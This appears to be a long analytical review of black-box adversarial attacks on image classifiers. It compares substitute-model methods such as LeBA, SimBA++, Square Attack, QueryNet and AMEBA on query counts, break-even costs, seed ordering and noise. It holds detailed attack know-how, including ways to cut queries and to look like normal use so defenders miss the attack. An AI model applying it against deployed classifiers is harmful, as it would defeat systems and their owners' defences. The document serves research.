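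The usual measure of gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a short step of length t along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss changes by about

t × (length of the target's gradient) × cosine

A step whose direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's gradient therefore achieves 5% of what a step of the same size along that gradient would. But the attacker doesn't have the target's gradient, and the realistic alternative, a random direction, is usually much worse.

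Cheng and colleagues use the fact that the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages 1/D, where D is the number of pixel values. For a 299 × 299 colour image, D is 268,203, so the cosine for a random direction is typically 1/√268,203, or about 0.0019. A cosine of 0.05 is about 26 times as large.

Their formula for the error of a gradient estimate also gives the value of the substitute in queries. An estimate from q random directions is as accurate as a substitute gradient with cosine α when

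α² = q ÷ (D + q − 1)

The next table applies both results to a cosine of 0.05.

| Pictures | Pixel values | Typical random cosine | 0.05 as a multiple of it | Random directions needed to match 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.036 | 1.4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 2.8 | 8 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 0.0019 | 26 | 672 |

On ImageNet, a gradient that looks nearly useless can thus replace hundreds of queries, but on MNIST the same cosine is barely better than chance. Suya and colleagues took their measurements on the two datasets with small images, where abandoning the gradient was more reasonable. They don't publish the cosines, so it isn't clear whether "close to zero" meant 0.05 or 0.005.

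Near-zero cosines also seem hard to reconcile with the transfer results, since more than 60% of the candidates for the ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 targets fooled them directly. Suya and colleagues suggest that gradients are noisy and change sharply with small changes to the picture. If so, a long attack could average out some of the noise. For example, suppose an attack takes 100 steps of length 1, each with a cosine of 0.05 to the same useful direction, and the rest of each step is unrelated to the others. The useful parts add up to 5, while the unrelated parts partly cancel and add up to about 10, so the total change has a cosine of about 0.45 to the useful direction. Real errors are probably more alike from step to step, which would make the gain smaller. But a low cosine at each step doesn't rule out a useful attack overall, and TIMI's momentum and smoothing may work partly for this reason.

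Cheng and colleagues' own attack, P-RGF, shows how to use a weak gradient without trusting it too much. It estimates the target's gradient by querying short steps in directions of the form

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

Here v is the substitute's gradient, w is a random direction at right angles to it, and both have length 1. If λ is 1, the attack uses the substitute's gradient directly and makes no queries for the estimate. As λ falls, random directions get more weight.

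To choose λ, the attacker first estimates the cosine. One query a short way along v shows how steeply the target's loss changes in that direction. The attacker then estimates the full gradient's length from queries along a few random directions, and divides the slope along v by that length to get the cosine. The gradient's length usually changes slowly, so the attacker only has to measure it occasionally.

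Cheng and colleagues prove that λ should be 1 whenever

α² ≥ (2q − 1) ÷ (D + 2q − 2)

With α = 0.05 and D = 268,203, this holds for every q up to 336. An attacker who could make 336 queries for one estimate would therefore do better to make none and use the substitute's gradient unchanged. This limit is half the 672 in the table because random directions need fewer queries to improve a mixture than to replace the substitute.

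Yang and colleagues compared P-RGF with RGF, the same search without a substitute. On ResNet-50, the substitute cut the mean number of queries per successful attack by 83%, from 1,340.2 to 229.6. The reduction was 35% to 43% on the three Inception networks and 17% on VGG-16. The substitute was ResNet-152, so its similarity to ResNet-50 probably explains much of the difference. These results are good evidence that frozen gradients carry some information about the target.

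The same idea has since spread to attacks that use only predicted labels. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines gradients from one or more frozen substitutes with random directions. A rough estimate that uses only signs is efficient for the random directions because they all have similar cosines to the true gradient. The attack measures each substitute's gradient more precisely because these gradients vary in quality.

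Gradient similarity still matters. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an experiment with 16 pairs of small MNIST networks, eight trained to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also found that transfer fell as the gradients became less alike, this time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

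Both papers were looking for defences, but their results also support LeBA's aim. If training could raise the cosine from 0.05 to 0.10, each short step would achieve about twice as much. Suya and colleagues were probably right that gradients differ greatly between networks, and Lord and colleagues were right that a very different gradient can still be useful. How far LeBA's training changes the cosine is unknown, because Yang and colleagues report the queries it saved but not the gradient similarity before and after training.

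### Square Attack: a search without any substitute

Attacks that use no substitute are often not far behind those that use a frozen one, which casts doubt on how much the frozen gradients help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), for example, relies only on random changes and the target's scores.

The L-infinity version first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. It lightens or darkens each colour channel of a stripe by as much as the distance limit allows. At each step, the attack then picks a square at a random position and, in each colour channel, shifts all the square's pixels to either the upper or the lower limit, chosen at random. It keeps the change if the target's margin loss falls. The squares start large to make quick progress and shrink to make finer corrections. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, which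 leaves their sides about one-sixteenth of their original length.

The L2 version can't change each pixel by a fixed maximum independently, because the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes. It picks two windows at random, removes the change from one and uses the freed allowance to strengthen the change in the other.

Both versions of Square Attack use almost the whole distance limit from the first query, whereas SimBA starts at the original picture and moves away in small steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are especially sensitive to the stripes and squares that the attack uses. Lord and colleagues describe this choice of shapes as another way of transferring knowledge about networks. In that sense, Square Attack starts with information about how similar models fail, even though it has no substitute.

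Yang and colleagues compared Square Attack with their own methods under the L2 limit, using the same 1,000 pictures as in their main tests. The table gives the mean number of queries.

| Target | Square Attack, successes only | LeBA, successes only | Square Attack, with failures | SimBA++, with failures | LeBA, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 351.9 | 243.8 | 409.8 | 373.3 | 302.3 |
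| ResNet-50 | 401.4 | 178.7 | 420.6 | 197.1 | 188.5 |
| VGG-16 | 142.3 | 145.5 | 142.3 | 175.8 | 155.4 |
| Inception-V4 | 475.6 | 347.4 | 637.5 | 583.1 | 472.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 670.3 | 514.2 | 1,146.1 | 951.8 | 836.7 |

On VGG-16, Square Attack needed an average of 142.3 queries, compared with 145.5 for LeBA. It also succeeded on every image, so its lead grows to 13 queries when failed attacks are included. An attacker facing this target would have gained nothing from using a substitute or training it. On the other four targets, LeBA needed 26% to 55% fewer queries than Square Attack, with failed attacks included.

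The source of that advantage varies by target model. On ResNet-50, the frozen substitute in SimBA++ accounts for almost all of it. On Inception-V3, SimBA++ saved only 36.5 queries compared with Square Attack, and LeBA's training saved another 71. Similarly, on Inception-V4, SimBA++ saved 54.4 queries and training saved another 110.2.

The case for training is clearer on defended targets. Against three defended versions of Inception-V3, SimBA++ averaged 499.2, 551.8 and 547.4 queries with failures included, and Square Attack averaged 458.2, 565.5 and 531.8. The frozen substitute gave SimBA++ little or no advantage over a good random search. LeBA needed 389.7, 459.5 and 461.1 queries, or 13% to 19% fewer than Square Attack. Most likely, SimBA++ uses its frozen substitute in a fairly weak search, and training partly makes up for that.

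An attacker can also combine Square Attack with frozen substitutes. Suya, Suri and colleagues did this in their survey, where warm starts saved about 95% of Square Attack's queries. Yang and colleagues suggest combining Square Attack with their own method in future work. Comparing such a combination with and without training the substitutes would be more informative than another test against SimBA++.

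Andriushchenko and colleagues object that the query savings reported for attacks using substitutes leave out the computation needed to train the substitutes, which is especially large on ImageNet. This objection matters much less for an attacker who downloads a trained ResNet-152 than for one who has to train a network from scratch.

### Attacking the easiest pictures first

In a batch attack, feedback can also help the attacker choose which images to attack. An attacker who needs any ten adversarial examples from 1,000 seeds can start with the seeds that look easiest and stop after ten successes. Suya and colleagues do this in two phases.

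The first phase tries only direct transfer. The attacker uses the local models to craft a candidate for each seed, then ranks the candidates by how many local models they fool, from most to fewest. Ties go to the candidates that took fewer PGD steps. The idea is that an image that quickly fools the local models is probably close to the target's class boundary too. The attacker then queries the target once with each candidate, in this order.

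If the attacker needs more examples after trying every candidate, the second phase runs query searches on the failures. The target has already returned scores for each of them, so ranking them takes no further queries. For an untargeted attack, the ranking uses

loss = log(score of the true class) − log(highest other score)

A candidate with scores of 0.50 for the true class and 0.40 for its closest rival has a loss of 0.22. One with 0.90 and 0.05 has a loss of 2.89, so the attacker searches from the first candidate before the second.

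Suya and colleagues compared this order with a random one, in which the attacker finishes the hybrid attack on each seed before moving to the next. They also worked out the best order in hindsight. The next table gives the total queries when AutoZOOM is the search method. The CIFAR-10 attacks were untargeted and used three ordinary local models against the robust target, while the ImageNet attacks were targeted.

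| Target | Examples wanted | Best possible order | Two-phase order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CIFAR-10, 1,000 seeds | 10 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 24,054 |
| | 20 | 20.0 | 54.2 | 49,372 |
| | 50 | 50.0 | 218.2 | 125,327 |
| | 100 | 107.8 | 826.2 | 251,917 |
| ImageNet, 100 seeds | 1 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 15,046 |
| | 2 | 2.0 | 38.6 | 45,136 |
| | 5 | 3,992 | 18,351 | 135,406 |
| | 10 | 34,949 | 78,844 | 285,855 |

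The largest saving in the paper, from 24,054 queries to 20.4 on robust CIFAR-10, did not involve retraining. The hybrid attack trains on by-products of query searches, but the attacker found the ten examples behind this figure before starting any search. The attacker also ranked the candidates using only the local models, so their order didn't depend on the target.

Most of the saving came from postponing the searches. When Suya and colleagues tried the transfer candidates in random order, ten examples took 100.8 queries. Trying every transfer candidate before any search therefore cut the total by a factor of about 240, and ranking the candidates cut it by another factor of five.

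The figure also depends heavily on how many examples the attacker wants. About 101 of the 1,000 candidates transferred directly, so an attacker who needs ten can take them all from this easy group. As the easy seeds run out, the number of queries per example rises, from about two for the first ten examples to about 12 for the last fifty of the 100. Attacking all 1,000 seeds would take about 1.66 million queries in any order, or roughly 2,500 per success. On ImageNet, only about three candidates transferred, and the total rose from 38.6 queries for two examples to 18,351 for five.

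Once direct transfers are exhausted, the target's scores can help decide which seeds to attack next. To find ten more adversarial examples on robust CIFAR-10, Suya and colleagues report using 1,248 queries when they ranked the remaining seeds by the target's loss, 3,465 when they ranked them by local PGD steps and 26,336 when they took them in random order. The 1,248 probably includes the 1,000 queries of the transfer phase, because a further ten examples added only 312. Using the target's scores thus improved the order considerably without any change to the local models.

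This ranking works best when the scores come from transfer candidates. In a separate test on ImageNet, Suya and colleagues ranked the original pictures by the target's loss and searched from those. Finding the first adversarial example took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 in random order. They suggest that ImageNet networks fit natural photographs too closely for the loss to predict how hard each one is to attack.

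Choosing more suitable substitutes also reduced the number of queries. With the two adversarially trained models, ten examples on robust CIFAR-10 took 11.8 queries instead of 20.4, and fifty took 63.8 instead of 218.2. These models were robust before the attack began, so the gain came from choosing better substitutes and leaving them unchanged.

An attacker can combine seed ordering with retraining, but the two suit different attackers. One who needs only a few examples, from any pictures, can stop before the attack has produced any training data. Ordering saves little for an attacker who must alter particular pictures, or nearly all of a large set, because the difficult ones can't be avoided. The long searches on those difficult pictures also produce most of the data a substitute could train on.

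## How many inputs must be attacked before training pays

The NeurIPS reviewer who called LeBA's gain marginal also thought that training helps only an attacker who attacks many images at once, perhaps 1,000, and that few attackers need to do that.

Yang and colleagues replied that, in one test, a trained substitute also helped on new pictures. The reviewer answered that the substitute still had to learn from 1,000 pictures first, and that attacking so many at once was not a "practical scenario".

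LeBA's pseudocode attacks one image at a time and carries the updated substitute over to the next, so the word "simultaneously" overstates what the method requires. The attacker could spread the work over months, provided the target's owner doesn't replace the model in the meantime, but the number of images does matter.

### Reusing the trained substitute on new pictures

In the test they cited, Yang and colleagues ran LeBA on their usual 1,000 images, froze the substitute at its final weights, and used it in SimBA++ to attack another 1,000 ImageNet images. For comparison, they also attacked the new images with the original ResNet-152 as the substitute. The means below count each failure as 10,000 queries, and the last column shows the reduction in queries when they reran the attack on the images used for training.

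| Target | Success rate on new pictures, original → trained | Mean queries on new pictures, original → trained | Saved on new pictures | Saved on training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 99.7% → 99.8% | 212.5 → 171.0 | 20% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% → 100% | 110.4 → 97.2 | 12% | 8% |
| VGG-16 | 100% → 100% | 98.6 → 96.2 | 2% | 16% |
| Inception-V4 | 98.8% → 98.9% | 362.2 → 323.5 | 11% | 18% |
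| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 97.6% → 97.6% | 558.0 → 523.8 | 6% | 12% |

The trained weights reduced the mean on all five targets, so the substitute had learned something about the targets that wasn't specific to the first 1,000 pictures. Nearly all of the percentage reduction carried over on Inception-V3, and roughly half did on Inception-V4 and Inception-ResNet-V2.

On VGG-16, almost none of the saving carried over to new pictures. The remaining saving of 2.4 queries is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, since three runs of SimBA++ against VGG-16 on the first set of pictures differed by up to 5.6 queries. The test therefore gives no good evidence that training against VGG-16 helps on new pictures.

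The new pictures were also much easier to attack. On Inception-V3, SimBA++ with the original substitute averaged 212.5 queries on them, compared with 373.3 on the first set. Yang and colleagues chose the new pictures at random from those that Inception-V3 classified correctly, so the other four targets may have misclassified a few before the attack began. That can't explain the drop on Inception-V3, but the second sample may have contained fewer hard pictures.

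Yang and colleagues conclude that LeBA could keep learning throughout its use: "the more attack images, the better attack performance". Their test doesn't establish this, because they measured the benefit only after 1,000 images. A second measurement after 2,000 would have shown whether the substitute was still improving.

### The break-even number

The number of later pictures needed to repay the training is

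break-even number = extra queries spent on training ÷ queries saved per later picture

The numerator of this fraction depends on why the attacker ran the first 1,000 attacks. Suppose the target is Inception-V3 and the attacker wanted all 1,000 pictures misclassified anyway. LeBA trains on trials that the pixel search already makes, so the training adds no queries. The attacks would have taken about 373,300 queries with a frozen substitute, and they took 302,300 with LeBA. The attacker has therefore saved about 71,000 queries before starting on any new pictures.

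Now suppose that the attacker attacked the first 1,000 pictures only to train the substitute. All 302,300 queries then count toward training. The trained substitute saves 212.5 − 171.0 = 41.5 queries on each new picture, so the attacker would need to attack 302,300 ÷ 41.5, or about 7,284, new pictures to save as many queries as training used. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues cited, training would cost about $726 and save about 10 cents on each later picture.

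The next table gives both cases for every target.

| Target | Saved if the first 1,000 were wanted | Cost if they were only practice | Saved per new picture | New pictures needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 71,000 | 302,300 | 41.5 | 7,284 |
| Inception-V4 | 110,200 | 472,900 | 38.7 | 12,220 |
| ResNet-50 | 8,600 | 188,500 | 13.2 | 14,280 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 115,100 | 836,700 | 34.2 | 24,465 |
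| VGG-16 | 20,400 | 155,400 | 2.4 | 64,750 |

These break-even numbers are imprecise. About 10 of the 41.5 queries saved on Inception-V3 come from a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the success rate, which is one picture in 1,000. Without that picture, the break-even number would be about 9,500. The VGG-16 figure is much less reliable because the true saving could be zero, in which case attacking more pictures would never make up for the queries used in training.

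The calculation also assumes that the attacker saves the same number of queries on every later picture. If the saving is a constant percentage, attacking harder pictures offsets the training sooner. On Inception-V3, the attacker would save about 73 queries on each picture as hard as those in the first set, and would offset the training after about 4,100 such pictures. The saving could also shrink if later pictures differ from those in ImageNet, the source of both sets, because a substitute trained on one kind of picture may help less with another. It could also shrink if the owner retrains the target, because some of what the substitute learned may no longer apply.

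Few attackers would have a reason to alter more than 7,000 pictures against one classifier, so the reviewer's doubts are justified if the first attacks are only practice. But attackers rarely need to practise, because they can train the substitute on the pictures they want to alter as the attack proceeds. Whether training is worthwhile then depends on how soon the substitute becomes better than the one they started with.

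### How soon the saving appears

Yang and colleagues don't report how the query count changed during a run, but their averages give a rough idea. On Inception-V3, LeBA saved an average of 71.0 queries per image while it was training and 84.1 on the same images with the final weights. If the saving had grown steadily from zero to 84.1, the average during training would have been only about 42. The substitute therefore seems to have done most of its learning early in the run.

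On the other targets, the average saving is also more than half the final saving, ranging from 57% on ResNet-50 to slightly over 100% on Inception-V4. The figure over 100% may be due to a few extra failures rather than the substitute getting worse towards the end.

As a simple model for Inception-V3, suppose that the saving rose steadily and then stayed at 84.1. To average 71.0, it would have to level off after about 310 images. The next table shows what LeBA would save an attacker who stopped earlier under this model.

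| Pictures attacked | Queries with a frozen substitute | Queries saved by training | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,733 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 37,330 | 1,350 | 4% |
| 310 | 115,700 | 13,000 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 373,300 | 71,000 | 19% |

On these assumptions, training is practically worthless for an attacker with ten pictures, as the reviewer says, but it gives a modest benefit to one with a few hundred, so 1,000 is not a minimum. The model also suggests that Yang and colleagues' practice run was longer than necessary. Practising on 310 pictures would take about 103,000 queries, and the attacker would have saved that many after about 2,500 new pictures instead of 7,284.

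Training might help even on a single picture if that picture is very hard to attack. LeBA updates the substitute after every 24 trials, so a picture that takes 5,000 queries produces about 200 updates, all based on near-copies of that picture. These updates could improve the substitute's gradient around that picture, where the attacker needs it. Testing this would require restoring the original weights before each picture, and Yang and colleagues report no such test.

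Attacking more inputs helps only if training reduces the queries each attack needs. When Suya and colleagues tuned their substitutes on ordinary CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM needed 183 more queries per adversarial example than with frozen substitutes. Attacking more inputs would have increased the total number of extra queries, unless the substitutes had eventually improved.

Chen and colleagues defend large batches for a different reason. They argue that the average number of queries per picture matters more than the total, because a defender can easily notice a long series of nearly identical pictures, while a few queries on each of many different pictures look like normal use.

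This is a reasonable argument for an attacker who has many pictures to alter and fears detection. It gives less support to LeBA, which sent Inception-V3 an average of 302 versions of each picture while training. Chen and colleagues also don't show how QueryNet performs on a small batch, because their ablation tests vary the distance limit and the number of substitutes but not the number of pictures. With 100 pictures, the substitutes would have only 100 examples to learn from in the first round, so QueryNet would probably lose much of its advantage.

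### AMEBA: whether to train or attack with the next query

LeBA and the hybrid attack get training data from searches they run anyway. An attacker who sees only labels and relies on transfer has a harder choice, because a query used to label a training example can't also test an adversarial one. Papernot and colleagues fixed the amount of training in advance. In *AMEBA*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021) instead have the attacker choose before each query whether to train or attack, based on how well each has worked so far.

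They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. The attacker starts with a substitute trained on a few labelled examples and keeps a count of successes and failures for each of the two actions. All four counts start at 1. The attacker then repeats these steps until the queries run out:

1. Draw a random number for each action from a beta distribution set by its two counts. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and tend to fall near the action's success rate, but they vary widely while there are few results. Choose the action with the higher number.
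2. To train, query the target for the label of a new example, add it to the training set and retrain the substitute. This counts as a success if the substitute's accuracy rises in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a tenth of the labelled data for testing.
3. To attack, take the next example from a queue and craft an adversarial version on the substitute. If it fools the substitute, send it to the target, and count a success if it fools the target too. If it doesn't, return the example to the end of the queue without making a query and try the next one.
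4. Add the result to the chosen action's counts.

Step 1 is called Thompson sampling. Suppose attacking has succeeded six times out of ten and training three times out of ten. With the starting counts included, attacking has 7 successes and 5 failures, and training has 4 successes and 8 failures. The random numbers average 7/12, or 0.58, for attacking and 4/12, or 0.33, for training. The attacker will usually attack, but will still train in about one round out of ten. If the attacks begin to fail, their average falls and the attacker trains more often.

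Calzavara and colleagues ran their main tests on three two-class tabular datasets: Spambase (emails), Wine Quality and CodRNA (RNA sequences). The targets were two kinds of decision-tree ensemble and a logistic regression, and the substitute was a linear support vector machine. The attacker had 1,000 queries and used 100 of them to label the first training examples.

For comparison, the researchers tried 15 fixed plans that trained on between 100 and 800 examples and then attacked without further training. The next table shows the number of successful adversarial examples against a random forest, one of the tree ensembles. The best fixed plan was picked in hindsight, so a real attacker couldn't have known which one to use. The distance limits are L2 distances on features scaled from 0 to 1.

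| Data | Distance limit | Best fixed plan | AMEBA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.10 | 245 | 395 | 61% |
| Spambase | 0.15 | 462 | 560 | 21% |
| Wine Quality | 0.20 | 230 | 241 | 5% |
| Wine Quality | 0.25 | 406 | 454 | 12% |
| CodRNA | 0.10 | 290 | 411 | 42% |
| CodRNA | 0.15 | 475 | 560 | 18% |

AMEBA also did better on images. With 3,000 queries against four MNIST networks, it produced 22% to 40% more adversarial examples than the best fixed plan.

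The fixed plans show that too much training can reduce the total number of successful attacks. As the training set grew, a larger share of attacks usually transferred, but fewer could be attempted. On Spambase, 89% to 94% of the best fixed plan's attacks fooled the random forest, compared with 78% to 84% of AMEBA's, yet AMEBA fooled it more often in total. At the tighter distance limit, AMEBA succeeded 395 times, so it must have made roughly 500 attacks, leaving about 400 queries for training after the initial 100.

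However, much of AMEBA's advantage may come from its queue, which lets it retry examples that failed on the substitute. When Calzavara and colleagues discarded those examples instead, AMEBA did worse than the best fixed plan against both tree ensembles on Spambase. The fixed plans could attack each example only once, since their substitute never changed after the training stage.

The fixed plans also had fewer examples to attack than AMEBA. They took their extra training data from the 900 examples reserved for attacks, so a plan that trained on 500 examples in total used 400 of the reserved ones and had 500 left to attack. AMEBA took its training data from a separate supply and kept all 900. A fixed plan could run out of examples while it still had queries left. A fairer test would give both methods the same separate supply, and might show a smaller gain from choosing each action adaptively.

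AMEBA also doesn't calculate whether training is worth the queries it uses. It counts any rise in the substitute's accuracy, however small, as one success, the same as fooling the target. The number of remaining queries doesn't affect the choice either, although training can help hundreds of later attacks if done on the first query and none if done on the last. Calzavara and colleagues plan to test other ways of scoring the training action. One possible score is the estimated rise in transfer rate from the latest training, multiplied by the number of attacks still to come.

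The attacker could also get some training data without extra queries. Each attack returns the target's label for an altered example, but AMEBA's pseudocode never adds that labeled example to the training set. Suya and colleagues' experience on CIFAR-10 is a reason to be careful about adding such examples, although AMEBA would add only one altered version of each example, not hundreds of near-copies.

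### The cost in computing time

Training also takes computing time, which is the only extra requirement LeBA places on an attacker who wanted to attack the first 1,000 pictures anyway. Yang and colleagues report no running times or GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), so the extra time has to be estimated.

By a common rule of thumb, computing a gradient takes about three times as much work as running an image through the network once. HOGA differentiates a second time, which roughly triples the work again, so each stored trial takes about nine passes. Without training, SimBA++ runs ten gradient steps of TIMI for every 20 rounds of pixel search, or about one pass per query. Training therefore raises the attacker's own computation about tenfold.

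Against Inception-V3, this comes to around three million passes through ResNet-152 for the 1,000 pictures, which would probably take one modern GPU hours. The saving in queries was about $170 for Inception-V3 but only about $21 for ResNet-50, where it might not cover the computing bill.

Chen and colleagues report that QueryNet, running on four V100 GPUs, took 0.15 to 0.65 seconds per adversarial example on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or about 0.6 to 2.6 GPU-seconds. A full attack on a 10,000-image test set took 1.6 to 7.2 GPU-hours. These times include the architecture search.

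They also show how quickly the resources needed increase as the attacker trains more substitutes. The next table is for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 with an L2 limit of 3.

| Substitutes | Mean queries per picture | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.65 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 8.76 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 7.56 | 15.7 |

Using three substitutes instead of one saves about 39,000 queries over 10,000 pictures but takes 2.6 more GPU-hours. At $2.40 per thousand queries, this saves money if a GPU-hour costs less than about $36. Using five instead of three saves only 12,000 more queries and takes another 12 GPU-hours, so it saves money only if a GPU-hour costs less than $2.40. These figures support Chen and colleagues' choice of three as a compromise.

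The QueryNet paper's claim that the attack has "no significant disadvantage on computation time" is harder to judge. The paper compares QueryNet with ZOO, which took 56.35 seconds per CIFAR-10 image against QueryNet's 1.40, but ZOO is an old attack that makes an enormous number of queries. The paper also describes LeBA, SimBA and several other attacks as much slower because their code doesn't process images in parallel, but it gives no times for them. An attack that processes images one at a time can take longer and still do less computation in total.

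QueryNet's timings also cover only small images. On ImageNet, both Chen and colleagues and Suya and colleagues found that retraining during the attack took too much computation. Suya and colleagues used ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 as their local models there.

Yang and colleagues could train a network of similar size on ImageNet images, probably because LeBA uses each query result for only one update, while the hybrid attack repeatedly trains three models on a large sample of its past query results. An attacker with limited computing power could train the hybrid attack's models as LeBA does, using only each new group of results, but the models might then forget what they learned from earlier images.

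AMEBA retrains its substitute after every training query, and its cross-validation requires at least ten more rounds of training each time. This is fast with a linear model on tabular data, where complete runs took 61 to 607 seconds on an ordinary computer, or at most 1.63 seconds per successful example. Calzavara and colleagues give no times for MNIST, where the substitute was a neural network. Repeating the procedure hundreds of times with an ImageNet network would be impractical, so an attacker would have to retrain less often and find a faster way to test whether the substitute had improved.

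In *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues avoid retraining. They argue that retraining a complex model is slow and may be impossible without suitable data, while ready-made models are easy to find. Their attack, EigenBA, keeps such a model frozen and uses the features it computes before its final classification, so the model doesn't need the same classes as the target.

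EigenBA looks for the pixel changes that alter those features the most, then tries each one on the target in both directions, as SimBA does. To find them, the attacker must compute how every feature responds to every pixel value and then decompose the resulting matrix. This takes enough computation that Zhou and colleagues do it only once for each group of directions they try. A frozen substitute therefore still requires computation for each picture, but an attacker with only a few pictures avoids training that later attacks would never use.

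## How much the returned scores can teach

Extra computing time helps an attacker only if the target's answers contain something useful to train on. The three main retraining attacks all need a target that returns scores, but they keep very different parts of each answer.

| | Hybrid attack | LeBA | QueryNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from each answer | The top label | The true class's probability before and after a small step | The scores of all classes |
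| Pictures | Many near-copies of each seed | Near-copies that differ by one small patch | A few versions each of thousands of pictures |
| Starting weights | Trained for the task | Trained on ImageNet | Random |
| Use of each example | Repeated, in large samples | One update | Repeated, in random samples |

Suppose a search lowers a target's probability for "cat" from 0.90 to 0.60 over 200 steps. The top label is "cat" throughout, so the hybrid attack adds 200 nearly identical images with that label to the substitute's training data. Training on them pushes the substitute towards full confidence in "cat" for all of them, which makes it less sensitive to the changes that lowered the target's probability. LeBA would use the same steps to train the substitute to lower its own probability for "cat" too. QueryNet would also use the scores of the other classes.

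The hybrid attack therefore resembles adversarial training, which also pairs altered pictures with their original labels. This may be why tuning made the MNIST models much harder to fool.

LeBA also discards information. An ImageNet target returns 1,000 probabilities, but LeBA trains the substitute on only the true class's probability. A step that barely changes that probability may still raise the probability of the most likely wrong class, but the substitute never learns this. Training on that second probability as well would take one more gradient per trial and no extra queries.

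### Why tuning may have failed on CIFAR-10

The table suggests three reasons why tuning sharply reduced transfer on ordinary CIFAR-10: narrow data, forgetting of earlier learning, and a loss function based on labels. No experiment described so far changes only one of these, so any ranking of them is an inference.

Narrow data can't be the whole explanation, because LeBA's training reduced queries on most targets even though its images are more alike than the hybrid attack's. Each LeBA trial differs from the last by only a single blurred patch.

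Networks often lose earlier learning when they train on new data without revisiting the old. The hybrid attack risked this because natural photographs made up at most 2% of each full training sample. QueryNet avoids the problem by starting with random weights, so it has no earlier learning to lose. LeBA's substitute had a lot of earlier learning, yet after about 12,000 updates it worked slightly better on new pictures than its original version. One likely reason is that it trained on each group of trials only once.

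Retraining can help without a loss aimed at gradients. LeBA's training still saved some queries when it matched only the target's probabilities, and QueryNet doesn't match gradients either. Both methods train on scores. The most plausible explanation for the poor result on CIFAR-10 is the combination of labels and near-copies, because labels hide the small differences that near-copies could otherwise reveal.

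This explanation doesn't easily fit MNIST, where the same combination helped. The looser distance limit on MNIST may have let searches pass through more classes on the way to the goal class, making the labels more varied.

One experiment could distinguish between the explanations. An attacker would save the by-products of one CIFAR-10 run and tune three copies of the local models on them: one with labels, one with full scores, and one with labels and natural photographs making up half of each sample. If only the second copy kept its transfer rate, the labels would be the cause. If only the third did, forgetting would be the better explanation. If all three got worse, narrow data would become the most likely cause.

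### Why LeBA needs a trained network

LeBA's usual substitute, ResNet-152, has about 60 million weights. A buffer of 24 trials supplies at most 24 score changes and 24 starting probabilities, or 48 numbers. Many of these numbers carry overlapping information, because trials from the same picture share a starting probability, and when adding a patch fails, the search subtracts the same patch, which changes the score by roughly the opposite amount. The 24 trials may therefore cover as few as 12 directions in a picture with 268,203 pixel values.

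An enormous number of different weight settings would fit so few measurements. Which one the training reaches depends mostly on where it starts.

Suppose a linear model has three weights whose correct values are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and one measurement reveals only the first. A trained model with weights of 0.8, 2.1 and 2.9 is updated to 1.0, 2.1 and 2.9, which are all close to correct. A model that starts with all its weights at zero is updated to 1.0, 0 and 0. Both fit the measurement perfectly, but only the trained model is useful for predicting the effects of other changes to the input. Large networks aren't linear, but they behave similarly when each update is small.

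Shared filters also help, because without them LeBA would learn only about the pixels it had tried. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so correcting its response to a patch in one corner can improve its response elsewhere.

This may also be why the UNet that Yang and colleagues tried in place of HOGA helped so little. It had no trained filters to spread the effect of a few measurements.

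LeBA makes roughly 290,000 queries across all 1,000 images, and these return at most 580,000 numbers, or about one for every hundred weights in its substitute model. QueryNet can start with random weights because its networks are much smaller and its first round alone returns ten scores for each of up to 10,000 images.

### What noise does to a small change

LeBA learns from differences between nearly equal scores, and even slight noise can hide these differences. For example, if the target gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and a step changes it by 0.002, the target's owner can hide the change by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each returned score.

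- The true change in the log probability is about 0.002 ÷ 0.90 = 0.0022.
- The noise in each log probability is about 0.01 ÷ 0.90 = 0.0111.
- The noise in the difference between two of them is √2 × 0.0111 = 0.0157.

The noise is about seven times as large as the signal. If the noise is normally distributed, a single trial shows the correct direction of the change only about 56% of the time.

The attacker can repeat both queries and average the answers. Averaging n pairs divides the noise by √n, so about 50 pairs bring the noise down to the size of the signal. The direction is then right about 84% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 200 pairs.

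LeBA normally needs one query per trial, because it already has the starting picture's score. At 50 queries per trial, a limit of 10,000 queries would allow about 200 trials, enough for about eight updates of the substitute.

The attacker could also leave the trials noisy and let the errors cancel over many updates. Errors cancel less well among trials from the same picture, because those trials share one starting score and any error in it shifts them all the same way. The search makes this worse by keeping pictures whose true-class score looks low, which favours pictures whose score was measured too low by chance. The stored starting score will then tend to be too low, making later steps seem less helpful than they are.

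Noise also distorts LeBA's scale factor γ, which shrinks as the observed changes grow. In this example, noise makes those changes nearly six times as large on average, so γ would settle at about a sixth of its noise-free value. The useful part of each training target would shrink with it.

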